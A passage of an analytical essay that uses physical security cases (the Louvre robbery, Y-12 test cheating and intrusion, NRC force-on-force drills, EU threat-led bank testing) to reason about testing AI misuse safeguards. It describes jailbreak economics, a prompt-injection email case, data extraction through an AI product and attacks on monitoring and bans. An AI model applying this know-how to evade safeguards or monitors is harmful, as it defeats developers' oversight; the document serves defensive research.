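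Guards who arrive in time must still stop the intruders. Snell multiplies the chance of interruption by the chance that the guards then capture, kill or drive off the intruders, and calls the product the system's effectiveness. In Snell's table, ten guards have a 0.9 chance of stopping seven intruders, so a site with a 0.71 chance of interruption has an effectiveness of 0.64. Four guards have only a 0.06 chance of stopping seven intruders, so faster alarms hardly raise the effectiveness.

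The Louvre investigators said much more about timing than about this second factor. Museum staff had trained for terrorist attacks, in which their job was to get visitors to safety, and they did the same during the robbery. In 2024, only 3 percent of the staff in the department responsible for surveillance had training in theft and intrusion. The private guards and the museum's own response staff reached the road in time to stop the thieves destroying evidence, including traces of DNA that helped police find the suspects. It is harder to say whether they could also have held men with power tools and waiting motorbikes, so 30 more seconds would have given them a chance to stop the robbery but no guarantee.

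### Rating a site by its worst path

Most sites have many possible paths, and an intruder needs only one. Snell's *Path ANalysis* describes training software that generates every path on a diagram of a site, calculates the chance of interrupting the intruder on each, and rates the site by the path where that chance is lowest.

Suppose an invented museum has two ways in, a door and a balcony. The door has two sensors, with 0.9 and 0.8 chances of detecting an intruder, and the balcony has one, with a 0.3 chance. All three are early enough to count. The chance of interruption is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98 at the door and 0.3 at the balcony, so the museum's rating is 0.3, the lower of the two. If the museum spends its budget on a third door sensor with a 0.9 chance of detection, the chance of interruption at the door rises to 0.998, but the museum's rating stays at 0.3. Spending the same money on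 a second balcony sensor with a 0.8 chance would raise both the balcony's chance of interruption and the museum's rating to 0.86.

Between 2016 and 2025, the Louvre spent a little over €90 million on security, most of it on gates that can close off the grounds and on a contract for guards outside. Only about €3 million went to the master plan for new security equipment. The gates may well have been worth having, but they did nothing to slow down someone on a lift beside a public road.

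Averaging the paths can hide this kind of mistake. If the invented museum's door had started at 0.5, raising it to 0.98 would have lifted the average of the two paths from 0.40 to 0.64 without making the balcony path any harder for a thief. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) compared an expected-value method with a worst-case method for sites that combine physical and computer security. It found the worst-case method better suited to analysing a facility because it can identify the path an adversary would most want to take.

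An intruder's best path can be one that sounds less alarming than the alternatives. In Sandia's 2011 exercise, students must assume that the intruder has a stolen badge and PIN for one of the entrances. That route has a 0.84 chance of detection, compared with 0.8 for breaking through the vehicle doors, so breaking through the doors is slightly better for the intruder.

One weakness of the measure, even for buildings, is that it assumes the intruder knows the site as well as the analyst does. A planner who has studied the building may know it that well, but opportunists will often try the obvious door, and a better door does stop them.

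Second, the formula assumes that sensors miss independently. Suppose two cameras each catch 80 percent of intruders when someone is watching the screens. Together they should catch 96 percent. If nobody is watching half the time, they catch only 48 percent, and adding more cameras could never raise this above 50 percent. The Louvre's cameras all depended on one crowded control room. Layers of AI safeguards can have the same problem if a single trick defeats several of them.

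### The same comparison for AI misuse

The rule about timing applies quite directly to AI. A monitor that leads to a ban may work in time against an attack that takes weeks of requests, but if the attacker needs only one answer, the safeguard has to block that answer before the attacker reads it.

Choosing the worst path takes more work when the paths lead to different outcomes. Every route into the Apollon Gallery led to the same jewels, but a strong model gives an attacker more help than a weak one. The Sandia formulas also leave out the attacker's costs, which matter too and seem to have been low at the Louvre. Euronews' *Inside the Louvre heist* (2026) reports that, according to transcripts of their questioning, the alleged thieves joined the plan two or three days beforehand for as little as €15,000 to €25,000.

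A simple way to include both is to multiply the chance that a path works by the capability it gives the attacker, and subtract the cost:

return = chance of success × capability − cost

The chance is for a whole project, including repeated attempts. Capability means what the help is worth to this attacker, and cost covers money, time and the risk of getting caught, all in the same units. All values below are invented.

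| Path | Chance of success | Capability | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a guarded model | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | −5 |
| Use an altered open-weight model | 1 | 70 | 8 | 62 |
| Jailbreak a much stronger guarded model | 0.05 | 2,000 | 10 | 90 |
| The same model with better safeguards | 0.01 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |

In the first two rows, the attacker uses the open-weight model, and jailbreaking the guarded model is worse than doing nothing. A jailbreak would need a 72 percent chance of success to be as attractive as using the open-weight model, since 0.72 × 100 − 10 = 62. A developer who cuts the chance of a successful jailbreak from 5 percent to 1 percent therefore improves the safeguard without changing what this attacker does.

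The conclusion reverses in the third row, where the guarded model's capability is 2,000. A 5 percent chance of success is then enough to make the jailbreak the best path. Cutting the chance to 1 percent makes the open-weight model the best path again. The attacker now switches at 3.6 percent, because 0.036 × 2,000 − 10 = 62.

The switching point is the sum of the attacker's best alternative return and the cost of the jailbreak, divided by the guarded model's capability. Lowering the chance of a jailbreak reduces the expected harm from this attacker until the chance falls below that point, after which further reductions have no effect on them. The same jailbreak test can therefore be vital for one model and nearly irrelevant for another, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

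Adding another path, such as breaking into the account of a customer with fewer restrictions, can change the answer again. If this path has a 4 percent chance of getting the stronger model's help and a cost of 15, it returns 0.04 × 2,000 − 15 = 65, slightly more than the open-weight model. Account security is therefore the next thing to improve after the developer has improved the safeguards against jailbreaks.

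Nobody has good values for all three quantities. Jailbreak tests roughly estimate the chance of success and sometimes the cost, and uplift trials roughly estimate capability, but researchers usually run them on different models with different participants and goals. The values also depend on the attacker. A novice may be unable to alter an open-weight model, and a state may consider a cost of 10 trivial. Still, a developer can use rough ranges. If the jailbreak path is the worst choice across every plausible value, the developer doesn't need more exact estimates, and the red team's time is better spent on something else.

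### Where models differ from museums

A building has a limited number of doors, windows and walls, so an analyst can draw them all, but the analysis can miss anything the drawing leaves out. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes a computer version of the method for a single path, warns that analysts may overlook vulnerabilities if they don't identify the most critical scenarios for each target. A week after the robbery, the Louvre's head of surveillance wrote that the museum had not considered the scenario of 19 October, although the audit in its archives included a photograph illustrating it.

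Nobody can draw a complete diagram of the ways to misuse a language model. The possible inputs are practically unlimited, and an attacker can combine one model with another that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Because an AI system is rated by its worst known path, discovering another path can lower the rating but never raise it. The rating is therefore best read as an upper limit on the system's security.

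Attacks on models are also much easier to copy. Anyone can paste in a published jailbreak, but someone who wants to repeat the Louvre robbery needs another truck, another crew willing to risk prison, and another museum with a weak balcony. In the invented example, suppose a published jailbreak raises the chance of success against the weaker guarded model from 5 to 90 percent and cuts the cost from 10 to 1. The return rises from −5 to 89, so for everyone who has seen the jailbreak, a path that was not worth taking becomes better than using the open-weight model.

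This is a good reason to keep testing a path that currently looks unattractive, even though it closes again once the developer blocks the jailbreak.

The greatest difference may be who can act on the results. The Louvre owns both its doors and its balcony. Its departments failed to coordinate, but the museum could fix that by putting somebody in charge, and it has begun to. In June 2026 its new president told members of parliament that a senior police officer would start as security coordinator in July, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 90* (2026). Work on a larger control room was to begin in October, and installation of cameras around the whole perimeter in early 2027. The grille is also back on the balcony door.

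No company controls every path to AI misuse. A developer may find that its own model is well guarded but a rival's open-weight model is easy to misuse. The easier path, like the balcony at the Louvre, then belongs to someone else. The developer cannot raise the rating of the whole system by itself, but it can publish the finding, warn the rival or ask a government to step in. It can also keep its own safeguards strong enough that its next model, if much more capable, does not become the easiest path.

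## Nuclear sites and airports: choosing the adversary to test against

The formulas for interrupting an intruder, like those that fit the Louvre robbery, can only be applied to a specific intruder. A thief with an angle grinder gets through a window in three seconds, while one without power tools may still be outside when the guards arrive. So before anyone can test a site, somebody has to decide which intruders it must stop. For civilian nuclear plants in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes them in a document called the design basis threat. The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own version for nuclear weapons sites.

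### Who decides how strong the attackers are

The NRC has had a design basis threat in its rules since 1979. It describes people who might try to sabotage a site or steal nuclear material, and operators must be able to defend against them "with high assurance". The public wording in the US federal regulations is broad. The part on sabotage begins with "a determined violent external assault, attack by stealth, or deceptive actions". The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb they might bring in a confidential version, because these could help someone plan an attack.

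*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC chose the details of the adversary after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC's threat analysts used intelligence agencies' reports to check who had used each weapon or tactic, in what sort of country, how often, and against how well defended a target. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and decided against a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to get caught while preparing.

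GAO found this process generally logical but criticised the steps that followed. The analysts showed a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some weapons were prohibitively expensive to defend against, or would be used only by an enemy state and were therefore the government's responsibility. The analysts then dropped certain weapons and decided against a larger vehicle bomb. The NRC's commissioners left out two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. The commissioners considered it unreasonable to make private guards defend against these weapons, but had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their advice after further analysis, not because the industry objected, but GAO thought the process at least "created the appearance" of industry influence.

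Some limit is sensible, since nobody expects a power company to fight off an army. Choosing that limit always involves judgement. In advice to DOE's nuclear weapons agency, the National Academies found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies an adversary might use. But the NRC was deciding both what terrorists can do and what a company should have to pay to stop. If it excludes a plausible weapon because the defence costs too much, a plant can pass every test while the danger remains and nobody is clearly responsible for it.

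*GAO Report*, by POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns on nuclear security, gives the example of two NRC-regulated factories that made fuel for the navy. They held the same kind of material as DOE's weapons sites but prepared for about half as many attackers. The number of terrorists in an attack presumably wouldn't depend on which agency regulated the site.

AI developers could also write down which adversary they are testing against. OpenAI came close when it tested gpt-oss against an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and a seven-figure budget. For a chatbot, the description might cover how many accounts the attacker has, how many hours they will spend, what they already know and whether an insider helps them. Publishing an outline and keeping the details confidential would make sense here too, since an attacker who learns that testers stopped after 40 hours has a reason to keep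 trying for longer. GAO's criticism applies even more strongly to AI, because the NRC regulates other people's plants, whereas an AI developer often chooses the threat, pays for the defence and judges the results itself.

### Mock attacks on power plants

The NRC tests nuclear plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages an attack and the guards try to stop it. *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains the procedure. Inspectors first work through possible attacks on a model of the plant, then use what they learn to plan several commando-style raids with help from active-duty special forces. The attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and both sides use simulated weapons. A second set of guards protects the plant during the exercise. According to the NRC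 (2013), only the attackers and the inspectors know the plan.

The programme began in 1991. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* reports that before September 2001 each plant had an inspection about once every eight years, and the mock attackers often included guards from the plant itself. The NRC later trained a dedicated team of attackers and kept it separate from the plants' guards. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* says that a 2005 law requires an exercise at least every three years.

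Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that mock attackers achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 plants inspectors had tested by 1998, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. In recent years, about 5 to 10 percent of plants have failed the tests. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security.

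Even in a well-run exercise, the attackers are limited to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so a successful defence is little evidence that the plant could stop a stronger group. The NRC also warns each plant in advance, for safety, so the guards expect an attack.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to stop running the exercises. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants get a larger role in writing the scenarios, and after the current three-year cycle the NRC will only observe an exercise that the plant runs itself. The NRC also plans to stop providing the mock attackers. Its staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028, and Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) gives 2028 as the end date for NRC-led drills.

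The NRC defends the changes as more efficient. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says they save about half of the resources for inspections and that the agency will still approve the scenarios. In June, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed further cuts. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year. The rules would no longer require at least ten armed responders. Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year.

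The proposal would also let plants choose a different definition of a successful defence. Guards currently have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core. Under the alternative, the plant would have to keep any radiation release below a set dose. Lyman argues that terrorists could then cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without the NRC counting it as sabotage. A plant's record could then improve without any change in its guards, just as a jailbreak rate falls when the tester requires more judges to agree.

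The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares plant-run exercises to professional wrestling. The comparison may prove unfair, because a plant's staff know its weak points better than visitors do and could write harder tests. But they also have good reasons to write tests they will pass, which has been a problem at DOE before.

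### Guards who had seen the test

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that someone had let two of the guards watch the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

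Investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had leaked details of tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and which wall the attackers would choose. Witnesses also described parking trucks where the defenders could use them as cover, swapping in the best guards, and smearing mud or Vaseline over the sensors that register a simulated gunshot. The inspector general found the testimony credible but had no documents to support it.

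Two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They said guards practiced defending the most vulnerable areas, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might have mistaken good preparation for a leak. This could explain some of the testimony, but it doesn't explain the mud.

The problem extended beyond Y-12. GAO observed three NRC inspections, and at one of them a lapse may have given the guards advance knowledge of the scenario. In The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, a consultant who had worked with DOE calls such cheating "not uncommon", because a loss counts against the guards. At Y-12, the company that employed the guards also helped plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on its performance.

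A rehearsed test can greatly overstate a site's strength. Suppose guards stop 95 percent of the attacks they have rehearsed and 50 percent of all others. If four fifths of the attacks in a test are rehearsed, they will stop 86 percent of all attacks in the test, but an intruder who tries something new still has a 50 percent chance of getting past the guards. DOE ran the June 2003 test to get data for Y-12's security plan, so the false result could also have led planners to leave a weakness unfixed.

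AI developers have a similar problem even when no one cheats. They should train their models on the attacks red-teamers discover, but a later test with the same attacks then measures how well the model learned them. A low success rate for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, may partly reflect training against that one attacker. Attackers whose methods the training team has never seen would give a better estimate of how well the model resists attack. The developer can add their attacks to the training afterwards, as long as it uses new attacks for the next test.

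Y-12 had another leak nine years later. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how inspectors found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle in August 2012. The inspectors had come to Y-12 because of a break-in the month before. According to Oak Ridge Today, the copy was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key", and supervisors said they had not noticed the heading, but the inspector general did not believe them.

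### Three protesters with bolt cutters

Early on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun, a housepainter and a gardener cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The three peace activists defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that they had not really expected to get past the first fence, which they assumed was electrified.

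Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. According to the Washington Examiner's *Intrusion embarrasses ‘Fort Knox of uranium’*, the site had added guards and barriers to meet standards described as three times tougher than those before September 2001.

The alarms worked, but the guards repeatedly missed the protesters, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). One guard checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and did not notice the protesters in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work. The guard who eventually drove over did not see the protesters until they walked up to the vehicle to surrender.

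Wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that the guards assumed every alarm was false, according to *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities*, an account that Schneier posted in 2015. A fifth of the site's cameras were not working that night, and one covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 didn't class cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait, and the maintenance staff were also busy installing an $85 million security upgrade. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) later found that the upgrade had increased the number of false and nuisance alarms.

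A government assessment in May 2012 had correctly found that Y-12 was very likely to detect intruders, but it covered only the alarm system, not the people who had to respond to it. Routine equipment checks confirmed that a device was sending a signal, but not that all its features worked. One broken feature, had it worked, would probably have exposed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. SEJ's *Security Lapses at Nuclear Complex Identified 2 Years Before Break-In* reports that classified reviews had warned in 2010 of broken cameras and poor maintenance.

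Officials knew about the backlog of repairs but believed they had no power to make the contractor deal with it. Members of Congress criticised this "eyes on, hands off" approach at a hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013). The NRC will need to avoid the same approach when it only observes plants' exercises, although it says its inspectors will still make plants fix any problems they find.

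A test against a strong adversary can easily miss this kind of neglect, because guards who know that commandos are coming will take an alarm seriously and probably check their equipment first. The protesters arrived unannounced on an ordinary night. But they did not get inside the uranium building, so their break-in is weak evidence of whether armed thieves could have stolen anything. Y-12 needed crude, unannounced tests as well as mock assaults.

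AI safeguards also need upkeep. A classifier might be missing from one version of a product, or reports of suspicious accounts might pile up unread. An elaborate search for a universal jailbreak may miss both problems. A tester could find them by sending plainly forbidden requests through every version of the product, without warning the staff who handle alerts, and timing how long they take to act.

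False alarms are a particular danger because human reviewers who had to check them all might soon start to dismiss alarms, as Y-12's guards did. Even the monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built to detect attacks spread across accounts would raise thousands of false alarms a day at a large service.

### What hijackers did after metal detectors

Even if a site passes every test, attackers may just go elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from American airports, which installed metal detectors in 1973, after which hijackings fell sharply. The economist Walter Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that he and Todd Sandler expected terrorists to behave somewhat like businesses, switching to a similar kind of attack when one kind became harder to carry out.

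Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such switches in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. They combined this with intervention analysis, which estimates how much the numbers changed when a government introduced a policy. For a single kind of attack, a simple version is:

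hijackings this quarter = *a* + *b* × hijackings last quarter + *c* × *D* + random variation

*D* is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so *c* is their immediate effect. Because each quarter's number also affects the next, the long-run effect is *c* ÷ (1 − *b*). With invented values of −4 for *c* and 0.5 for *b*, there are four fewer hijackings in the first quarter and eventually eight fewer per quarter. An equation for kidnappings can then show whether they rose after the same date.

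Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomatic targets, but that kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside) increased. In earlier work with Jon Cauley, they judged metal detectors the most successful of four policies against terrorism (Enders, Sandler and Cauley, 1990) and found a similar rise in other hostage-taking (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*).

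These studies count attacks, so they can't show whether any particular would-be hijacker turned to kidnapping instead. Only 20 of the quarters in the data came before 1973, so anything else that changed terrorism around then could look like an effect of the detectors.

The fall in hijackings is better established than the displacement. *Testing a rational choice model* used a different method, survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of a new attempt changes over time. It also found that hijacking attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and police at checkpoints. A systematic review that Public Safety Canada summarises accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but says only that there "may" be displacement to other kinds of terrorism. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

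Reviews of measures against burglary and other ordinary crime have generally found that displacement is partial, because some offenders move to other targets and others give up. Crime sometimes also falls at nearby unprotected places, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection ends. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. The fall in attacks on diplomatic targets might be a similar effect, though embassies are not obviously close to airports in a way that would matter to a hijacker.

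The value of blocking an attack path depends on how many attackers switch to another path and how much harm they do there. Suppose a measure stops 100 attacks, but a share *d* of them happen in another form, each doing *h* times as much harm as an original attack. The measure then prevents the harm of 100 × (1 − *d* × *h*) original attacks. If half the attackers switch and do the same harm, it prevents the harm of 50 attacks. If half switch and do three times the harm, *d* × *h* is 1.5 and the measure increases total harm.

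With AI misuse, *h* is usually below 1 if the next model is weaker, so safeguards can be worthwhile even if every refused request goes to another model, as on the chikungunya platform. But *h* can exceed 1 if an adversary moves from a monitored service, which might have detected and stopped a long project, to an open-weight model on a private computer.

To estimate *d* and *h*, a developer would have to find out where blocked users went, for instance by asking other AI companies what they saw in the weeks after it banned a group. Enders and Sandler could detect displacement only because their data covered kidnappings as well as hijackings.

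## Tests that begin with intelligence about attackers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes one description of the adversary for all the power plants it regulates. Financial regulators in the European Union instead have each large bank pay a specialist firm to work out who is likely to attack it, and then have testers imitate those attackers. This is called threat-led testing.

### Who has to take the test

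According to *TIBER-EU* by the European Central Bank (ECB), the ECB and the EU's national central banks published the method in May 2018 under that name, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. Institutions took part voluntarily at first. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for selected institutions, normally at least every three years. According to ECB guidance (2025), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding.

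The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains those standards. By default, they cover the banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt an institution if its risks don't justify a test. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) quotes an official as saying in March that around 80 banking groups had received notice that they must run a test.

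### From intelligence to scenarios

The institution first chooses which critical functions to test, and the authority must approve the choice. The institution must then hire an external threat intelligence firm and choose its testers. Banks large enough for the ECB to supervise directly must hire external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff, but must hire external testers for every third test.

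The intelligence firm usually spends about four weeks researching the institution and its potential attackers. It examines the institution as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, what employees have posted online and ways into the building. It also studies who might target the institution, why, and how they usually work.

The firm turns this research into scenarios that run from the first break-in to a final objective, such as altering data or stopping a service. The scenarios must involve different attackers and techniques and together target every function in the test. The institution's test leader picks at least three. At most one may be based on an imagined future threat instead of the intelligence, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls this "scenario-X".

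When several institutions share a test, at least one scenario must also include an outside technology supplier's systems. A similar rule for AI developers would have directed testers towards the contractor's permissions that outsiders reportedly used to reach Claude Mythos.

### Twelve weeks on live systems

Only a small control team, the management board, the hired firms and the authority know about the test. According to the European Commission's rules, security staff who knew about it would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Y-12's guards had seen simulations of their test the day before, and American nuclear plants still get advance warning of their tests.

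The testers then attack the institution's live systems for at least 12 weeks. They may deceive employees or, with the institution's consent, try to get past its physical security. A mistake could crash a payment system or expose customers' data, so the testers report to the control team at least once a week. They may not deliberately interrupt critical functions.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, to let them continue. The final report must record this help, or the attack would look more successful than it was. A jailbreak test has no equivalent, because a refusal ends the attempt. If AI testers who failed to get past a model's refusals received a version that doesn't refuse, they could still find out whether the developer's monitoring would have caught them.

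When the attack phase ends, the security staff learn that it was a test. They write an account of what they noticed and replay the attack with the testers. The institution must then give the authority an analysis of each problem's cause and a plan to fix it. The test has no pass or fail result, and the ECB says its purpose is to learn. This may reduce the temptation to cheat that Y-12's contractor had when its fee depended partly on its performance.

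If an institution uses all the time the rules allow for preparation and follow-up, a test with even the shortest attack phase takes 14 or 15 months, plus the time the authority needs to review the reports.

### Ordinary weaknesses and high costs

The UK runs a comparable scheme called CBEST and publishes a summary of the results each year. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests. The testers most often imitated highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic, such as unpatched software, weak passwords, passwords saved in spreadsheets, and help desks that did little to check who was calling.

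These findings are indirect evidence for the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers prefer simple methods. Simple methods were enough for professional testers, and a state's hackers would presumably use the same openings if they found them. The Bank of England also counts 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test, but this count leaves out failed tactics, so it doesn't give a success rate.

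Evidence that threat-led tests make institutions safer is mostly testimony. A Danish official told the Eurofi seminar that voluntary tests since 2019 had improved resilience across the country's financial sector, and that attacking live systems gives insights "that traditional testing cannot deliver". The official may be right, but comparing later break-ins at tested and untested institutions would give stronger evidence. That comparison would be difficult because regulators select for testing the institutions whose failure would do the most damage.

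The main practical drawback is cost, which the ECB gives as a reason not to expect tests more often than about every three years. The Dutch central bank, DNB, offers a cheaper version called ART that an institution can fit to its level of security, and in 2024 the UK introduced one for a wider range of firms. AI developers would find the timetable harder to manage than banks do, since a model may be obsolete before a 15-month test of it ends. They could reserve the long tests for things that change more slowly, such as account checks, monitoring and how staff respond to alerts, and test each new model separately.

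The ECB also acknowledges that its testers cannot fully imitate real attackers, who may prepare for months and ignore the law. It therefore encourages institutions to give testers information that a patient attacker could have found. An AI developer could likewise tell testers roughly what its classifiers block, which the developers of the chikungunya platform had worked out for themselves.

### Microsoft starts from the damage

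Some AI red teams already use parts of this approach. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team records the system attacked, the actor the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact. In the paper's example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises messages. The assistant has trouble telling the instructions from ordinary text and shows the user a malicious link, which could lead to stolen data.

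The team recommends starting with impact, the last item in the record, and working backwards to the paths an adversary could take. A tester who starts from a favourite technique may find a weakness that leads to no harm. The team also considers what the system can do. For example, testing whether a small model obeys instructions written in an elaborate code is probably a waste of time if the model can't read the code.

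Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend simple attacks on whole products because they think real adversaries are most likely to try these. In one operation, the testers got an AI product to reveal its internal functions, had it write a script that ran them, and used the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the malicious instructions by hand. Their experience is good evidence that simple attacks work, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for what real attackers do.

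Their description of the actor is also much less detailed than a bank's. In two of the published case studies, the actor is just an "adversarial user" or a "scammer", with nothing about skill, budget or number of accounts. "Scammer" could mean one person or a criminal company with a hundred employees, and the two could afford very different attacks.

### Scale tests the monitoring too

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), written for the data company Scale AI, distinguishes between a model, the product built on it, and the system, which includes both along with the users, the monitoring and the staff who run it. The paper argues that a developer can stop much of the harm at the system level, for instance by banning a small group of users who send most of the harmful requests.

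Whether an attack is realistic depends on the attacker's access to the model. A company may ban someone who attacks its hosted model, so a tester shouldn't assume unlimited attempts. Attackers who have downloaded a model's weights can retrain it, so a tester who only sends it prompts is assuming too weak an attacker. OpenAI tested for this stronger attacker by retraining gpt-oss. Wang and colleagues also want testers to attack the monitoring by trying to complete a harmful task undetected.

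Success rates can mislead because they depend on which attacks the tester tries. A tester who finds one jailbreak that works and stops can report a 100 percent success rate. If the same tester also tries 99 that fail, the rate falls to 1 percent, although the model is just as vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues' confidence in bans looks a little optimistic, given that the operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of Anthropic's ban. A test of the whole system should therefore continue after the first ban and measure how long the testers take to get back in. They accept that refusals still have to work where a single answer could do catastrophic harm.

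### The stage before the attack

The Carnegie Mellon paper by Sinha and colleagues comes closest to recommending what European banks do. It argues that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. It recommends that AI red teams build profiles of attackers from threat intelligence and data about activity on their own systems, update these profiles often, and focus on the weaknesses that are both high-risk and likely to be exploited.

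The 99 AI papers lacked scanning and conventional hacking, and none reported a pre-engagement stage. In cyber red-teaming, the testers and the organisation use this stage to agree on the scope, the rules and the adversary. This may be the most important omission, because a team that skips the stage may never decide whom it is imitating. Some teams may have held these discussions but left them out of their papers.

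Sinha and colleagues also want testers and developers to agree in advance on who will report a problem and to whom. They describe a flaw that let researchers extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed it after the researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. In banking, authorities follow every test and can pass lessons from one to the next.

AI companies already have much of the intelligence they would need for a threat-led test. For example, Anthropic could base a scenario on the hacktivist who rotated stolen keys. The testers would get several customers' accounts, with those customers' consent, and a month to steal a planted file from a simulated network. The staff who handle alerts would not know about the exercise. The test would measure how far the testers got, when somebody noticed, and whether a ban stopped them, as well as how often the model refused.

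### What testers are told to look for

A scenario is also an instruction, and instructions affect what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some called for any kind of bad behavior from the AI, while others defined a single risk in detail.

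To measure the effect, the researchers then took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A second copy of the same model followed each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against each of five open-weight models. About 20,800 of the 22,500 runs produced a usable result.

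| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly, in some detail, precisely | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The last two rows are the least certain. Some of the five original sets of instructions had examples and others didn't, but the sets may have differed in other ways that could explain the results. The first row is better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, but its averages combine very different results. Against the best-guarded model, 13.9 percent of attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded, compared with 5.3 percent when the instructions named a specific physical harm, apparently because the request triggered the model's refusals.

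The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success rate nearly as much as which model was under attack. The researchers estimate that a typical change of model would raise a 17 percent success rate to about 21 percent, and a typical change of harm would raise it to about 20 percent. The main patterns were the same with a stronger attacking model. But models did all the attacking, and human testers might respond differently.

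Feffer and colleagues conclude that a test cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were not told to look for, and that testers should publish their instructions with their results. The same applies to a threat-led test. If the intelligence firm picks the wrong attackers, the testers will look for the wrong things, and a good result may be little evidence that the system can withstand the attackers it actually faces.

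### Attackers nobody has caught

The main objection to threat-led testing is that intelligence covers past attackers who were detected. The ECB tells intelligence firms to focus on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible", which could exclude an attack that nobody has tried yet.

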